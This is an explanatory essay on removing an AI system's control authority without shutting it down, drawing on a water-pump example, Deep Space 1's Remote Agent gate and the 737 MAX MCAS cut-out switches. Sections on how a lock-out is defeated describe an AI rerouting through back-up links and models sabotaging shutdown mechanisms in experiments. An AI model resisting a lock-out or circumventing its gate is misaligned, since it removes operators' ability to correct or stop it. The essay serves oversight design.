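# Taking control away from an AI system without shutting it down: emergency deauthorisation and lock-out

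## What emergency deauthorisation is, and why the core is left intact

Emergency deauthorisation means removing an AI system's power to operate equipment, accounts or other software while keeping the system running, or at least preserved. Operators resort to it when they lose trust in a system, for example because its behaviour has become erratic or an intruder may have taken it over. Whereas a shutdown acts on the computers that run the AI, deauthorisation acts on the links, permissions and passwords through which the AI affects the world.

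People can take control away from an AI system without shutting it down because an AI model does nothing by itself except produce output. In *The Law of Stop*, the legal scholar Oren Perez (2026) gives the example of a model asked to send an email. The model produces a request, and the email goes out only if an ordinary program with access to the mail account carries it out. If someone closes the account, the model can keep producing requests, but no email will be sent.

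### The parts of a waterworks

In an invented example, an AI system runs a city's water pumps. It reads tank levels and pipe pressures, forecasts demand, and every few minutes sends each pumping station a speed for its pumps. A small industrial computer at the station, called the pump controller, receives the command and drives the motors.

The *core* is the AI system's model, software and memory. *Control authority* is the system's ability to operate the pumps. Most of that ability depends on things outside the core: a network link to the stations, an entry on a list of permitted users, and *credentials*, which are passwords, keys or tokens that prove a program may use a service.

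In a well-designed waterworks, the AI's commands pass through a *gate*, a component outside the AI that can refuse them. The gate might normally reject a command to run a motor above its rated speed, but in an emergency it rejects everything the AI sends. *Five Primitives for Governing Autonomous AI Agents at Runtime* (2026) describes such a gate for software agents, AI programs that carry out tasks by operating other software. The gate checks a kill switch at every request, so an operator's decision to block the agent applies to its next action, without waiting for a credential to expire. This check slightly delays every request, so it has to be fast.

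A gate can refuse only what reaches it, so every path from the AI to an effect must pass through the gate. This condition is called *complete mediation*, a term from computer security. Saltzer and Schroeder made it a design principle in 1975 in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*: the system must check every access to every object for authority. In the waterworks, the paths include much more than the main network link. The pump manufacturer may have a remote maintenance connection, the older stations may have a back-up radio modem, and a script may copy the AI's overnight plan from a shared folder into the controllers.

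### Disconnect, make safe, change the codes

The operator first sets the gate to refuse the AI's commands. This order has to go to the gate, with proof of who is giving it, and should not depend on the AI's consent or judgement. Perez cites a documented case in which an agent shut itself down, deleted its files and handed over its administrator privileges on the instructions of a stranger who had changed his display name to match the owner's.

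Next the operator puts the pumps in a *safe state*, the condition chosen to do the least harm once the AI no longer has authority. Turning the pumps off would be a poor choice, since hospitals and fire hydrants would lose pressure once the tanks drained. An abrupt stop can be even more dangerous in a chemical plant, where, as Perez explains, the running process keeps heat and pressure under control. Halting it suddenly can cause the release that the operator wanted to prevent. The city's safe state is a fixed schedule in which each pump runs at hours and speeds that engineers worked out beforehand. This wastes some electricity but keeps the tanks full.

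Such a schedule has to exist before anyone needs it. In December 2025, the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and eight partner agencies published *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology*. The document advises infrastructure operators to set thresholds for falling back to non-AI systems and to plan how to bypass or replace the AI. It also warns that staff who rely heavily on AI may lose the manual skills they would need during a failure. A safe state that depends on an engineer balancing the network by hand may therefore become unavailable without anyone noticing.

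Last, the operator changes the codes. *Revocation* means declaring a credential or permission invalid before it expires; Saltzer and Schroeder's glossary defines it as taking away previously authorised access. In the waterworks, this covers the AI's own keys, any password stored where the AI could read it, and any access it had passed on to helper programs. The result is a *lock-out*, a deauthorisation that the AI cannot reverse and that lasts until an authorised person restores authority.

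Lockout is an older term from factory safety. The US workplace-safety rule, OSHA's *The control of hazardous energy (lockout/tagout)*, defines it as fixing a lock to a device that physically isolates a machine from its energy, so that nobody can operate the machine until the lock comes off. Push buttons and selector switches do not count as isolating devices. By the same standard, neither does a pause command that the AI itself has to obey.

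OSHA also prescribes an order, but it differs from the one above. The worker first performs an orderly shutdown of the machine, then isolates it, locks it, makes any stored energy safe and verifies the result. Shutting down before isolating works for a lathe because a lathe doesn't tend to turn itself back on. The water AI has to be disconnected before the operator switches the pumps to the fixed schedule, because if it still had authority, its next routine command would overwrite the schedule a few minutes later.

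If the first step were to revoke the AI's credentials, the pumps would keep following its commands while staff worked through what may be many separate systems. Never revoking the credentials is worse, because an AI cut off at one point can use them to log in at another, and so can an intruder who has copied them.

This order still has a weakness, because between disconnection and the safe state the pumps run on the last command they received, which may be the one that caused the alarm. Engineers can fix this by building the fallback into the equipment. According to Perez, plant safety systems are commonly designed so that loss of power or signal drives the process toward its safe state. A pump controller designed this way would switch itself to the fixed schedule after about a minute without a valid command, so the first two operations would happen almost together.

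The counterpart to stored energy in the factory rule is an *in-flight action*, one already issued or queued when the operator removes authority, which may still take effect. *Authorization Revocation for Long-Running AI Agents* (Zhu and Wang, 2026) describes an example in which the operator receives confirmation that a task has stopped, revokes the token that started it and sees the process exit. All three observations are correct, but a message that the task had earlier placed in another company's queue still takes effect. In the waterworks, the AI might have told a station at noon to fill a water tower at three the next morning, and the instruction is now stored in the station's own calendar. Staff must find and cancel it, or the controller must check at three o'clock whether the sender still has authority.

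Verification, in the same spirit, means trying the AI's old credentials on every known path and watching each attempt fail.

*Re-authorisation* is the conditions and steps for restoring authority. Under the factory rule, the employee who fitted the lock must remove it, after checks that the machine is intact and that everyone is clear. An employer may make an exception for an absent employee only with a documented procedure that is equally safe. For the pumps, reasonable conditions would be a known cause, a test on a simulated network, new credentials and a return of control one station at a time. Law offers little guidance on when operation may resume. Perez surveyed forty AI governance instruments and found none with a complete account of it.

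### Stopping the computation, deleting the model, cutting the power

Each of these more drastic measures still leaves some way for the agent's instructions to reach the pumps. Stopping the model's output does not cancel instructions already issued. Shutting down the server that runs the agent's program stops that copy, but a person or an automatic recovery process can start the program again elsewhere. Perez counts six places where an AI agent can be halted, from the model down to the electricity supply, and none of these halts undoes what the agent has already done elsewhere.

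Zhu and Wang point out that a process can stay active after it has lost its authority, and that the authority can remain in a stored credential or a scheduled job after the process ends. Checking whether the computer is running is therefore a poor way to tell if the pumps are safe from it.

Stopping the computation can also be hard. Large AI systems run across many machines, and there is no single plug to pull, as Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* put it in September 2026. An agent may also have started helper agents that each need stopping. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) argues for legal revocation, which depends at most partly on the agent's cooperation. It cites the problem of helper agents and the economic loss from terminating an agent in a high-stakes setting.

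Deleting the model is the most permanent measure but in some respects the least useful. It leaves the queue and the keys in place, and the city may be unable to do it, since the model probably belongs to a supplier who rents it to other utilities. Cutting the power is quick, but it stops only the local machines and may corrupt the logs that investigators would need.

### Reasons to keep the core, and the cost

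Leaving the core intact preserves evidence. Its memory may show whether the strange pump speeds came from a faulty sensor, a bad forecast or an intruder's instructions, and investigators can rerun the preserved model on the same inputs to see what it does. The AI Kill Switch Act, an American bill of July 2026, would require developers to preserve a model's weights (the numbers that training produced) and its operating records when the government orders a stop. A copy of the records should also be kept outside the core, because a system that can edit its own logs can corrupt them. CISA recommends logging an AI's actions under an identity separate from those of people and ordinary machines, which lets investigators tell the AI's commands from an engineer's.

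Other people may also depend on the core. The water AI might detect leaks and forecast demand for the electricity company, and neither job requires control of the pumps. The city can keep sending it sensor readings over a one-way connection. *Delegation Rights* (2026) applies the same principle to AI proxies that act inside a person's online accounts: the user should be able to end the proxy's authority without closing the account.

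Restoring the AI to service is also faster. If the alarm turns out to have come from a broken pressure gauge, the city repairs the gauge and gives the AI its authority back the same day, with its knowledge of the network intact.

This suggests that people will press the button sooner if pressing it by mistake does little harm. OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, now has a rule that seems to rely on this. According to Axios, staff who respond to an alarm about a dangerous agent must pause its activity unless they establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. That rule would hardly be practical if every pause destroyed something. *Five Primitives for Governing Autonomous AI Agents at Runtime* says that operators also hesitate to use a slow kill switch.

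The evidence is mixed, however. People may not use a stop even when it causes little disruption. Perez cites a finding from aviation that pilots break off only about 3% of unstable landing approaches, although the rules require it and a second attempt takes little more than extra time and fuel. Stops can also attract misuse. Washington's transit authority at first kept quiet about the stop buttons on its escalators because it feared that pranksters would press them and riders would fall. Making a stop less disruptive probably helps, but training and a clear rule about who must act, and when, seem to matter at least as much.

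Leaving the core running has one serious drawback, however, because it can still act through any path the operators missed. Perez observes that when an agent's program loses one tool, it may retry, substitute another or reroute the task. The AI can also act through people. If the control room still displays its recommended speeds and a tired engineer types them in, the AI regains part of its authority.

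Operators who fear this can suspend the core once the lock-out is in place and keep a copy of its memory. A suspended core sends nothing new, but its queued commands remain, and the city has no leak detection while the core is suspended. Suspending the core seems better when nobody trusts the list of paths, and leaving it running seems better when the list is short and someone has tested it.

### How a lock-out is defeated

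Deauthorisation probably fails most often by accident. People forget the overnight script, or the credential that a contractor set up for the AI two years ago, and the pumps keep receiving commands through it, though the AI has done nothing unusual. The remedy is to keep an up-to-date inventory of the paths the AI can use to send commands, and to test it.

An AI can also defeat a lock-out just by carrying out its ordinary task. Suppose the task is to keep a reservoir 80% full. After a lock-out, the fixed schedule lets the level drop to 70%. The AI's software registers the drop as a deviation to correct and classes the dead link to the pumping station as a fault. It switches to the back-up radio modem, as its designers intended for storms, and brings the level up again. The executive software in the AI experiment aboard NASA's Deep Space 1 spacecraft worked in this way, restoring the states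 it was set to maintain. Such a system can't distinguish a failure from a decision to take away its authority. Designers can add that distinction, or make sure that the recovery routes also run through the gate.

In deliberate resistance, the system recognises that it is being locked out and acts to defeat the lock-out because losing authority would get in the way of its goal. Perez reports experiments on thirteen models in which some sabotaged a shutdown mechanism in up to 97% of runs in order to finish a task. Those situations were contrived, and in a benchmark of realistic, benign scenarios the rate was about 16%, among the lowest for any kind of misaligned motive tested. Deliberate resistance overlaps with goal-keeping, since a model that disables a shutdown script to finish its work is also pursuing what it was told to do. But it requires a stronger defence, because an inventory of known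 paths will not stop a system that looks for new ones. The gate, the credentials and the logs must therefore all be kept where the core cannot alter them.

The three failures look alike at first from the control room, because in each one a pump that should be on the fixed schedule changes speed. Telling them apart requires the core's memory and a log that the core could not edit. A command dated before the lock-out suggests that nobody emptied the queue. Repeated attempts to restore the same reservoir level suggest that the core is still pursuing its goal, and an attempt to obtain new credentials or change the gate's settings suggests that it is resisting the lock-out.

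## The software gate between an AI and the Deep Space 1 spacecraft

In May 1999, NASA put an AI system called Remote Agent in control of Deep Space 1, a spacecraft about 120 million kilometres from Earth, with a software gate between the AI and the spacecraft. Deep Space 1 had launched in October 1998 to test twelve new technologies, and Remote Agent was the last to be tested. *Computer Program Assumes Spacecraft Command*, a press release from NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory, described it as the first AI software in primary command of a spacecraft.

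Controllers on Earth normally send a spacecraft a long list of timed commands. Remote Agent received goals and worked out the commands itself. *Remote Agent Experiment*, the team's validation report (Bernard, Dorais and colleagues, 2000), lists two goals for the flight: spend an hour a day determining the craft's orbit from pictures of asteroids, and run the ion engine for at most 12 hours. Three programs turned these goals into action. A planner took 50 to 90 minutes to draw up a schedule of activities. An executive broke each activity down into commands and sent them. A fault-diagnosis module called Livingstone compared the commands with the sensor readings, inferred which parts had failed and suggested repairs.

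Engineers wrote Remote Agent's models of the spacecraft by hand, so it has little in common with a modern language model. But like the AI in the waterworks, it could act only by sending messages to other software.

Remote Agent could command the ion engine, the camera, the navigation software, the attitude control system (which turns the craft) and a set of power switches. The project let it plan only turns that kept the solar panels facing the Sun, and capped its use of the engine because the craft had to meet an asteroid in July.

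### The RAX manager

Every message between Remote Agent and the spacecraft passed through a program called the RAX (Remote Agent Experiment) manager. It carried commands to the spacecraft, and sensor reports and navigation data back to Remote Agent. The manager was part of the ordinary flight software and was on board at launch, more than six months before controllers radioed the AI's own files to the craft in May 1999.

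The manager responded to three control messages. RAX-START made it unpack the AI's program from a compressed file and run it. RAX-STOP ended a normal run, and RAX-ABORT killed the AI's process if the manager detected something abnormal. Outside a run, the manager discarded any other messages, so the other programs on board could keep sending their reports whether or not the AI was running. Remote Agent therefore had control authority only between a start message and the next stop or abort.

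Nayak, Bernard and colleagues report in *Validating the DS1 Remote Agent Experiment* that at the end of a run, the manager immediately stopped all communication between the AI and the flight software, and then stopped the AI's process.

If the manager had stopped the process first, the gate would have stayed open while the process closed, and any of the executive's many concurrent tasks might have sent one more command. A hung program may also fail to close when told to. The manager could cut communication by itself, and after that, it mattered much less how long the process took to end. Closing the gate first also guarded against the executive's own emergency routine, which put the spacecraft into a standby state and asked the planner for a new plan when a plan failed beyond repair. If a shutdown had triggered that routine, its commands could have conflicted with those of the controllers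 taking over.

Cutting communication can leave a job half done, for example with the engine warmed up or the craft partway through a turn. The flight software has to deal with that, so the second operation, putting the hardware in a safe state, can't be left to the AI.

According to Nayak and colleagues, this tight control was important in convincing the project that ground controllers could easily recover the spacecraft. They designed the system and had an interest in its reputation, but the claim is plausible. The planner was the part the spacecraft team trusted least, and Bernard and colleagues concede that no method yet existed for describing how Remote Agent would behave in novel situations. Although the project could not determine in advance everything the AI might do, it could establish what would happen when someone cut it off, which is a much smaller question.

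Either ground controllers or the craft's own fault protection, the software that responds to dangerous failures, could disable the AI with a single command. Ground control alone would have been too slow, because a radio signal took more than 13 minutes to make the round trip and the craft could not communicate at all while it was photographing asteroids. The team set Remote Agent to react to faults slightly earlier than fault protection, so the AI had the first chance to fix a problem. If it took too long, fault protection would terminate the AI and handle the fault itself. Livingstone could also request an abort if the power or data system entered a condition that its models did not cover.

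### Why a device comes back on

The executive's goals are states to maintain for a certain time. Bernard and colleagues give the example "keep device A on from time x to time y". If the executive detects during that period that device A is off, it performs whatever commands are needed to turn it back on.

A task that turned a switch on also placed a lock on that state in the executive's database. When a sensor reading contradicted the locked state, the executive interrupted the tasks that relied on the switch and began a recovery. It might repeat the command, reset the device or, if Livingstone recommended it, switch to backup equipment.

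Suppose a controller on Earth loses trust in the AI and turns device A off, but leaves the AI's authority in place. The executive registers a fault and turns the device on again. The controller learns of this almost seven minutes later at the earliest, and a second "off" command takes almost seven more minutes to arrive, after which the executive repeats the repair. The controller can't keep the device off by repeating the command, even though the software has no aim of keeping control and is working as designed.

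Something similar happened during the flight. The project did not want Remote Agent to switch the camera off, because of concerns about temperature, so the team simulated a jammed switch throughout the first run. Rayman (1999), the mission's chief engineer, told the public that evening in *Dr. Marc Rayman's Mission Log* that Remote Agent tried to turn the camera off, found that it stayed on and tried several more times. It then made a new plan that allowed for the camera's extra power use. Rayman presented this as a success, and it was one as a test of fault recovery. It also shows how such a system responds when people withhold a control from it without telling it. The new plan was harmless, unlike the water AI's switch to its back-up radio modem.

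Operators could also have told the AI not to use a device. *Mission Operations with an Autonomous Agent*, by Pell, Sawyer and colleagues, describes additions to Remote Agent that let people on the ground do this or change its goals. This method is better for routine operations because the planner can take the restriction into account. In an emergency, however, unlike closing the gate, it relies on the software that the operators have stopped trusting.

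### The engine that stayed on

Controllers handed the spacecraft over to Remote Agent with one command on the morning of Monday 17 May, and confirmation arrived at 11:04 Pacific time. The first plan caused some apprehension because the planner's search differed from the one in rehearsals. The cause was a file of target asteroids that differed between the spacecraft and the ground test computer. Remote Agent then photographed its asteroids, turned the craft and started the ion engine.

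At about seven on Tuesday morning, the team noticed that Remote Agent had not shut the engine down as planned. The part of the AI that issued commands had hung while other parts went on working, according to SpaceDaily's *Bug In Deep Space Infects HAL* (1999), a reprint of JPL's status report. The spacecraft was healthy and in no apparent danger. The team left the AI running and sent it several low-level commands to find out more. At 4:10 that afternoon, a command from the ground ended the run. By then the experiment had met about 70% of its objectives.

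The team left a faulty system in charge of an engine for nine hours, but they had a good reason. Rayman reports that the extra commands provided clues to the cause, and stopping the process would have destroyed the hung state that the engineers wanted to examine. They faced this choice partly because none of the manager's three messages cut communication while leaving the process running. Terminating Remote Agent preserved its program file and logs, but not its working memory. With a fourth message, a "disconnect and hold", the team could have taken away the AI's authority at seven in the morning and kept the frozen process on board for later study, although they would have needed a separate way to query it.

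A back-up command, which Remote Agent had issued when it turned the engine on, shut the engine off. Rayman was probably referring to a timer that stops the thrust after a maximum time, which Bernard and colleagues list among the executive's functions. A command lodged in advance is an in-flight action, like the stored instruction to fill the water tower. It helped here because it still took effect after the part of the AI that issued commands had hung, but a stored command to start the engine would have been dangerous for the same reason. Designers can let an AI leave behind commands that move equipment toward its safe state and have the gate cancel all others.

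The team found the cause by late Tuesday afternoon. Two threads, parts of a program that run side by side, exchanged information in the plan-execution code without a *critical section*, a safeguard that stops one thread from interfering with a sensitive step in another. The timing usually caused no problem, but this time the wrong thread got ahead, and each then waited for a signal from the other, so neither could continue.

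The developers had run the program about 3,000 times on Earth without seeing this bug, according to JPL's *Remote Agent Experiment Meets All Objectives* (1999). A bug that occurs at random in one of every thousand runs would still have about a 5% chance of not appearing in 3,000 runs (0.999^3,000 ≈ 0.05). The runs on the ground also did not reproduce the spacecraft's timing exactly.

Model checking, in which a program systematically explores the orders in which events can occur, was better suited to such errors. *Formal Analysis of the Remote Agent Before and After Flight*, by Havelund, Lowry and colleagues, describes how they used it on an early version of the software and found five errors of this general kind. The developers acknowledged that testing would not have found these errors. One was identical to the bug that later occurred in flight in a different part of the system.

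The hang did not spread to the manager, which is the important fact for designing a lock-out. The ground's command to end the run worked even though the executive was stuck. The manager was a separate program, written in a different language, with a much simpler job. Of the 580 problem reports filed during development, 22 concerned the manager, compared with 233 for the planner and 100 for the executive. Some of that difference surely reflects the programs' sizes and how closely people examined them, but engineers could also hope to check a gate as small as the manager exhaustively, which they could not do for the planner.

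### Giving control back

The project gave Remote Agent its authority back on Friday 21 May, three days after taking it away, with the bug still in place. The team had written a patch, but the project refused to send it because there had been too little time to test it, and a known, rare fault seemed safer than new code. The team designed a shorter, six-hour run to cover the remaining objectives, tested it overnight on the ground and prepared a procedure in case the hang recurred. They judged from the ground tests that a recurrence was very unlikely in so short a run.

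This was a reasonable decision, although the cause of a failure is usually expected to be removed before a system returns to service. The engineers understood the fault, it had done no harm the first time, and they had just seen the gate work.

Friday's run met all the remaining objectives, but a report that the ion engine had completed one of its start-up steps was lost somewhere between the flight software and the RAX manager. Remote Agent's estimate of the engine's condition therefore no longer matched the real one. It correctly sent the engine no further commands and carried on with the rest of its plan. Bernard and colleagues never found the cause, but they note that repeating the sensor reports at intervals would have prevented the problem. When a single channel carries all messages, a fault in it can give the AI false information about its equipment as well as block its commands. After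 a lock-out, an AI left running will have outdated information about its equipment, and it needs fresh readings before anyone lets it issue commands.

### An AI that did not resist, on a craft that did not need it

Nobody tested the gate against a system trying to bypass it. Bernard and colleagues reasoned that Remote Agent could endanger the spacecraft only by using too much memory, processor time or radio capacity, or by issuing improper commands, because a single command could disable it completely. They tested for overuse by running a script designed to hog these resources. To catch improper commands, engineers reviewed those issued in rehearsals, and software checked them against the flight rules.

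This reasoning assumes that the disabling command will work, but a system trying to keep control would try to make it fail, perhaps by overwriting the manager or imitating messages from other flight software. Remote Agent and the manager shared a single 20-megahertz processor, so they were not physically separate. The assumption was still sound in 1999, because Remote Agent's models described engines, switches, sensors and thrusters, and the manager was not among the components it could diagnose or repair. Developers who now put similar gates in front of far more capable software agents cannot be sure that the disabling command will work.

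The other advantage was that the spacecraft could fly without the AI. Until early 1997, the project planned to make Remote Agent part of the main flight software. It then rebuilt that software from the code of an earlier mission, Mars Pathfinder, and reduced Remote Agent to an experiment of at most six days. Closing the gate therefore returned control to software that could already run the spacecraft.

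On 6 May, while controllers were still sending up the AI's files, the spacecraft detected a problem and its protective software put it into standby, a safe configuration prepared in advance. Rayman reports that controllers had it back in normal cruise by early the next afternoon. Full recovery took about a week, however, partly because standby had erased a software change that Remote Agent needed. The delay was one reason the time available for the experiment shrank from three weeks to one.

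Deep Space 1 was also cruising through empty space, where a spacecraft can wait. Pell and colleagues explain that a safe mode can keep a craft healthy for days or weeks until people on the ground decide what to do. They contrast this with Cassini's arrival at Saturn, when the craft had to fire its engine at the right time to enter orbit. If the main engine shut down during the burn, the software was to switch to the back-up engine and restart the sequence, because waiting for instructions would have meant missing the planet. Operators could safely cut off an AI then only if other software on board was ready to finish the burn.

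## The Boeing 737 MAX switches that cut off the pilots' motor too

Like Cassini, an airliner that has just taken off can't wait for instructions, and someone has to keep flying it. The two pilots of a Boeing 737 MAX could take control authority away from a program called MCAS by moving either of two switches, which stopped MCAS every time a crew used them. But the switches also cut off the electric motor that the pilots needed to undo what MCAS had already done. Of the two crews in the accident reports who used the switches, one landed safely and the other crashed, killing all 157 people on board.

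The Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS) was a fixed rule inside the flight control computers, not AI. It is useful here because the accident reports record, second by second, how pilots tried to take its authority away.

### What MCAS controlled

A 737's pilots raise or lower the nose by pulling or pushing the control column, which moves hinged surfaces on the tail. These surfaces are attached to the horizontal stabiliser, a small wing that can also tilt as a whole. Its tilt, called *trim*, determines where the nose settles when nobody touches the column. The cockpit trim scale runs from 0, fully nose-down, to about 17.

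One electric motor tilts the stabiliser. It takes commands from switches on the pilots' control wheels and from automatic systems such as MCAS. Pilots can also move the stabiliser without the motor by turning a trim wheel beside their seats, which works through cables. Moving the stabiliser by one unit on the trim scale takes about 15 turns of the wheel.

Boeing added MCAS so that the MAX would handle like its predecessors when its nose was too high (Creedy, 2019, *Lion Air MAX report finds Boeing, airline, pilots contributed to tragedy*). According to the *Aircraft Accident Investigation Report* (2019) by KNKT, Indonesia's accident investigator, MCAS activated when the autopilot was off, the flaps were retracted and the *angle of attack*, the angle between the wing and the oncoming air, exceeded a threshold. It then tilted the stabiliser nose-down. The aircraft had an angle-of-attack sensor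 on each side, but MCAS used only the one connected to the computer running it on that flight.

The pilots could override MCAS at any time with their electric trim switches. But five seconds after they released the switches, MCAS moved the stabiliser again if the sensor still gave a high reading. Boeing had assumed that pilots would trim back to neutral each time. With a faulty sensor, a brief press of the switch corrected the trim only slightly and let MCAS make another full movement.

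Boeing had also exempted MCAS from an older safeguard. On every 737, pulling the column back interrupts other commands to trim the nose down, so a pilot can stop them by instinct, without having to diagnose anything. Boeing exempted MCAS because it had to trim the nose down while the pilot was pulling back.

### What the switches cut

The two cut-out switches sit side by side behind the thrust levers. According to KNKT, moving either one cuts power to the trim motor, so neither automatic trim nor the pilots' electric trim works. Ethiopia's EAIB describes the switches the same way in its *Investigation Report on Accident to the B737-MAX8 Reg. ET-AVJ* (2022).

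On the earlier 737, pilots could cut off the automatic trim commands alone and keep their own electric trim, as the aviation-engineering blog Satcom Guru explains in *Stabilizer Trim* (2018). A later Satcom Guru post (2019) notes that no procedure told crews to do this, but argues that it would have been better than falling back on the manual trim wheel. A crew that followed the checklist in the older aircraft would therefore also have lost the motor. This option helped only pilots who understood the fault and were willing to depart from the procedure.

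One argument for the simpler arrangement is that a pilot with a runaway stabiliser has little time to work out which source of commands has failed. Cutting the motor's power stops commands from every source, including a stuck switch on the pilot's own control wheel. Afterwards, however, the pilots can move the stabiliser only by turning the trim wheel by hand.

### Denpasar to Jakarta, 28 October 2018

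The first of the three flights left Denpasar, on Bali, at about 14:20 (all flight times here are in UTC) with 182 passengers. Engineers had just replaced the left angle-of-attack sensor. The new one read 21 degrees too high, and the test after installation had not revealed the error.

Just after take-off, the captain's *stick shaker* came on and stayed on for about 96 minutes, until landing. This device rattles the control column to warn that the wing is about to lose lift. The captain compared the instruments, concluded that his own display was wrong and handed control to the first officer. An off-duty pilot in the cockpit's spare seat then warned that the aircraft was diving. The first officer said that the column was heavy and, after three automatic movements, that it was too heavy to hold back.

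The captain decided the problem was a runaway stabiliser, for which the checklist prescribes the cut-out switches. He used them, and the motor stopped at 14:28:08. A few minutes later he restored its power, MCAS almost immediately trimmed the nose down again, and he cut the power a second time. The crew trimmed with the wheel for the rest of the flight and landed in Jakarta at 15:56.

The deauthorisation worked during the flight, but it failed as a lock-out because nothing kept it in force afterwards. After landing, somebody returned the switches to normal, which restored MCAS's authority. In the maintenance log, the captain reported disagreeing airspeed and altitude readings and a warning light, but not the stick shaker or the cut-out. He also filed a safety report, which described trim "running to the wrong direction". The airline's safety department acknowledged the report at about 08:30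 the next morning, two hours after the aircraft had crashed.

Remote Agent also went back into service with its fault unfixed, but its engineers had found the fault and decided to accept the risk. Nobody in Jakarta made that decision. If moving the switches had set a warning that only an engineer could clear, someone would at least have had to ask why a crew had needed to move them.

### Lion Air 610

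The same aircraft took off from Jakarta at 23:20 UTC, early on 29 October local time, with 189 people on board. Both pilots were experienced, with about 6,000 flying hours for the captain and about 5,200 for the first officer. The stick shaker again started during take-off.

At 23:22:33 the flaps finished retracting, and over the next ten seconds or so the automatic trim moved the stabiliser from 6.1 to 3.8 units. The captain had the flaps extended again. MCAS worked only with the flaps retracted, so this stopped it from moving the stabiliser. The crew could not have known this, because neither the flight manual nor their training mentioned MCAS. When the flaps were fully retracted again at 23:25:27, MCAS resumed.

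For the next five minutes the captain countered almost every movement with his electric trim, about once every 15 seconds, and mostly kept the stabiliser above 5 units. The first officer was busy with the checklist for unreliable airspeed, which had taken him more than a minute to find. Air traffic controllers did not know how serious the problem was and kept sending new headings. Neither pilot identified a runaway stabiliser or touched the cut-out switches.

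At 23:30:48 the captain asked the first officer to take over. The first officer pulled hard on the column but trimmed in shorter bursts than the captain had. MCAS moved the stabiliser from 5.4 to 3.4 units, and he recovered a tenth of a unit with a one-second press. Less than a minute later the stabiliser was at 0.3 units, he was pulling with a force of 93 pounds (42 kilograms), and the aircraft was descending at more than 10,000 feet a minute. The recording ended at 23:31:54, a minute after he said he had control.

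From the time the flaps came up until the end of the flight, the recorder registered at least 26 automatic nose-down commands and at least 34 nose-up commands from the pilots. The captain had kept the aircraft flying with the electric trim, which the cut-out switches would have disabled. If he had used the switches just after one of his longer corrections, the aircraft would have been close to trim and the crew would have needed to turn the trim wheel only a little, but just after an MCAS movement they would have had to restore the trim by hand.

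### Ethiopian 302

In the weeks after the Lion Air crash, Boeing and regulators told airlines about MCAS and how to counter it. According to Aviation Week's *Ethiopian-Led 737 MAX Probe Ignores Human Factors Issues*, pilots received written instructions but no formal training.

On 10 March 2019, Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 took off from Addis Ababa. Within seconds the left sensor's reading jumped to 74.5 degrees, while the right one showed about 15. The captain had some 8,100 flying hours, 103 of them on the MAX; the first officer had 361 hours in total. EAIB gives this sequence:

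| Time (UTC) | Event | Stabiliser afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| 05:40:00 | MCAS trims nose-down for 9 seconds, starting from 4.6 units | 2.1 |
| 05:40:14 | Captain trims nose-up for about 2 seconds | 2.3 |
| 05:40:22 | MCAS trims again; from 05:40:28 the captain trims against it for 9 seconds | 2.3 |
| 05:40:38 | Crew cuts the motor's power, at a speed of 332 knots | 2.3 |
| 05:40:43 | MCAS issues a third command, without effect | 2.3 |
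| 05:43:11 | With power restored, the crew makes two short nose-up inputs | 2.3 |
| 05:43:21 | MCAS trims nose-down for about 5 seconds | 1.0 |
| 05:43:44 | Recordings end | |

The switches removed MCAS's authority completely. The software kept running and issued a command at 05:40:43, but the stabiliser did not move. However, the stabiliser had stopped at 2.3 units, exactly half the setting before the first activation, and from then on the pilots had to hold the nose up by force. They pulled with an average force of 94 pounds (43 kilograms) for two and a half minutes, and the nose dropped when only one of them pulled.

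The pilots also tried to turn the trim wheel by hand. AeroInside's *Ethiopian B38M near Bishoftu on Mar 10th 2019, impacted terrain after departure* summarises the cockpit recording, which includes a sound like the wheel's handles folding out at 05:41:09 and both pilots straining to turn it. At 05:41:56 the first officer said it was not working. They would have needed about 35 turns to return the trim to 4.6 units.

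Satcom Guru's *Stabilizer Trim Loads and Range* (2019) explains why the wheel was so stiff. When the stabiliser is far out of trim, the air pushes hard on it. Pulling the column adds the load from the hinged surfaces, and the wheel has to turn a screw that bears both loads. Easing the column would have made the wheel lighter but let the nose fall, and the aircraft was only about 3,000 feet above the airfield's elevation. High speed made the wheel even harder to turn. The engines stayed near take-off thrust for most of the flight, and the aircraft passed its maximum operating speed of 340 knots at 05:41:21.

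At 05:43:04 the captain said that pulling was not enough, and soon afterwards the recorder picked up a click like that of the cut-out switches. The crew probably restored power so that they could use the motor again. The motor did work, but they pressed the trim switches only briefly. About five seconds after the last press, MCAS trimmed the nose down and the aircraft went into its final dive.

In the waterworks, the operator closes the gate first and then puts the pumps in a safe state. On the MAX, that order could trap the crew, because the switches that cut off MCAS also cut off the motor they needed to bring the aircraft back into trim. They had to trim first, while MCAS still had its authority, and then cut the power within five seconds of their last trim input. The Ethiopian crew cut the power in time, about a second after the captain's nine-second correction ended, but he had not trimmed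 far enough. A switch that cut only the automatic commands would have let them stop MCAS first and then trim without hurrying.

A cut-out therefore has to leave the operator's own controls working. The city would repeat the mistake if it cut off the AI by unplugging a network that its engineers also used to set the pumps. Testing only the switch would not reveal the problem, because the AI's commands would stop as they should. The engineers would discover it only when they next tried to change a pump's speed.

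### Crew or design

The investigators disagree about how much the Ethiopian crew could have done. According to AviationPros' *Final Report on Boeing 737 Max Crash Sparks Dispute Over Pilot Error* (2023), EAIB's report blames only Boeing and concludes that repeated MCAS commands put the aircraft into an unrecoverable dive. American and French investigators objected publicly, which is rare among agencies that have worked on the same accident.

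The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) argued that the crew could have recovered by following the procedures they had. According to AINonline (2022), the NTSB said that enough nose-up electric trim would have kept the column forces manageable throughout the flight, even after the cut-out. It also criticised the draft report for not examining whether the pilots understood how speed affected those forces. It called EAIB's finding about missing documentation misleading, because Boeing had sent all operators information on MCAS four months before the crash.

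The point about trimming is sound as far as the mechanics go. Lion Air 610's captain held off the same software for five minutes with his electric trim, without knowing what it was. The Ethiopian crew also let the speed build up, and when the first officer suggested cutting out the trim motor, nobody had yet restored the aircraft's trim.

It is much weaker as a defence of the design. The crew had less than three minutes between take-off and the moment they cut power to the motor, and they spent it dealing with a rattling column, disagreeing airspeed displays, a ground-proximity warning and an autopilot that would not stay engaged. The high thrust was partly a result of the same faulty sensor, whose readings had left the automatic throttle without valid commands, and the crew received no explicit alert about this.

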